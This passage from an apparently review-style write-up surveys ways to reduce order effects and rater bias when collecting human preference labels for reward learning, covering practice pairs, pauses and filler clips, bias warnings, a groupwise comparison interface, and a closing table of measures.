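| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Average labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| "My criteria cover new situations" (1 to 7) | 3.86 | 5.05 |

Raters were more consistent with FARPLS but took 39 per cent longer. The study tested the system's components together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the range of each feature first. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how clear they felt about these ranges, the measure an early preview should improve most.

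Consistent answers can still be biased. If a repeated pair keeps the same layout, someone who always chooses the left clip will give the same answer every time.

Answers to the varied pairs in FARPLS are used as data, so raters don't have to give any extra answers. Ten separate practice pairs before a session of 500 would add 2 per cent to the number of answers. Practice suits streaming ratings best, but a learning agent hasn't produced its best clips when the session starts. The designer would have to take examples from an earlier run, and examples that are much too good could make raters too harsh.

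### Pauses and fillers

A pause between items might weaken the previous item's influence on the next rating. The best evidence comes from *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski's study of admission and hiring interviews. Interviewers assessed a candidate less favorably when they also saw strong candidates, and the candidate immediately before had the most influence. In the admission interviews, this influence weakened with longer breaks and was close to zero by the next day.

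What happened during the break mattered more than its length. A candidate seen about an hour earlier had less influence if the interviewer had seen someone else in between. This suggests inserting a filler clip instead of an empty pause. The filler would also influence the next rating, but if the same clip came before every item, its effect would be roughly constant and would mostly cancel when items are compared.

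Even short breaks between answers can greatly lengthen feedback collection for reward learning. Christiano and colleagues gathered the 900 answers used to train their backflip in less than an hour. A ten-second pause after each answer would have added two and a half hours, and a two-second filler clip would have added half an hour.

Pauses also work better for single ratings than for king-of-the-hill comparisons. In Bhui's experiments with abstract images, a puzzle before the final choice weakened the advantage of the last image, while puzzles between images weakened the advantage of the first. Unless the rater can see both options again, a delay can therefore change how much the bias favors the incumbent or the challenger without removing it.

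### Warnings to raters

Telling raters about a bias takes only a few seconds, but it doesn't seem to work well. In an experiment described in the encyclopedia article *Anchoring effect*, researchers warned people that an anchor would bias their answers and asked them to correct for it, but these people still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no anchor. A later study found that paying people to be accurate didn't solve the problem either. Echterhoff and colleagues add that a warning screen can itself become an anchor.

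According to the article, the most reliable approach is to have people consider the opposite. A rater about to keep the incumbent could first name one thing the challenger does better. Hodges found smaller order effects when people listed reasons for their opinions. This would fit any of the query designs, but writing a reason could easily take longer than the three to five seconds an ordinary answer takes, so it may be more practical to ask for one only on difficult pairs.

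### Several clips on one screen

Showing many clips together lets raters see the range and compare items without remembering them. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface that sorts clips into groups of similar behaviour and displays them on a circular chart. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Each answer produces as many labelled pairs as there are clips in the larger group.

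Ten people with reinforcement learning experience used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one, for 21 minutes each, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. Half started with this interface and half with the pairwise one.

| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | — | 86.7% more than pairwise |
| Wrong labels | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |

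The groupwise interface produced the better agent in seven of ten cases, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants found the interface more efficient but more demanding. Each group comparison produces several labels, so one wrong judgment can make several of them wrong, as in SeqRank.

A simulation also suggests that the extra labels from groupwise comparison are not always as useful as labels given separately. When every method had the same number of labels and the software chose the groups, groupwise comparison did worse than ordinary pairwise comparison. It did better when a simulated user chose the groups using the clips' true rewards, which real raters don't know.

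Kompatscher and colleagues did not measure order effects. Their interface should reduce how much users have to remember, but it also shows them their earlier choices as coloured lines, which may encourage them to repeat those choices. Long lists can also have strong position effects, as on Stack Exchange. The interface would replace king of the hill rather than improve it, and it could handle streaming clips only by collecting them into batches first.

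### Which measures have been tested

| Measure | Order effect it addresses | Extra cost | King of the hill | Streaming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random order for each rater | Place in series, carry-over | None | Partly; incumbent's advantage remains | Stored clips only | Tested only elsewhere |
| Choosing the next item | Influence of earlier decisions | No answers, but needs a quality estimate | Possible for challengers | Stored clips only | Tested only elsewhere |
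| Swapping places within a pair | Preference for a side or for the first clip | None, or a few repeats to measure it | Yes | Pairs only | Tested in reward learning, with AI judges |
| Reversing incumbent and challenger | Incumbent's advantage | About two answers per measurement | Yes | Not applicable | Untested |
| Showing the incumbent again | Fading memory | Viewing time | Yes | Previous clip, in pairs | Tested only elsewhere |
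| Practice items that show the range | Calibration | Few or no answers | Mainly for strength of preference | Yes, if the range is known | Tested in reward learning, with other features |
| Pauses or filler clips | Carry-over | Time | Only with replays | Yes | Tested only elsewhere |
| Warnings | Anchoring | A few seconds | Yes | Yes | Tested only elsewhere, with little benefit |
| Several clips on one screen | Fading memory, calibration | More effort per answer | Replaces it | In batches | Tested in reward learning, but not for order effects |
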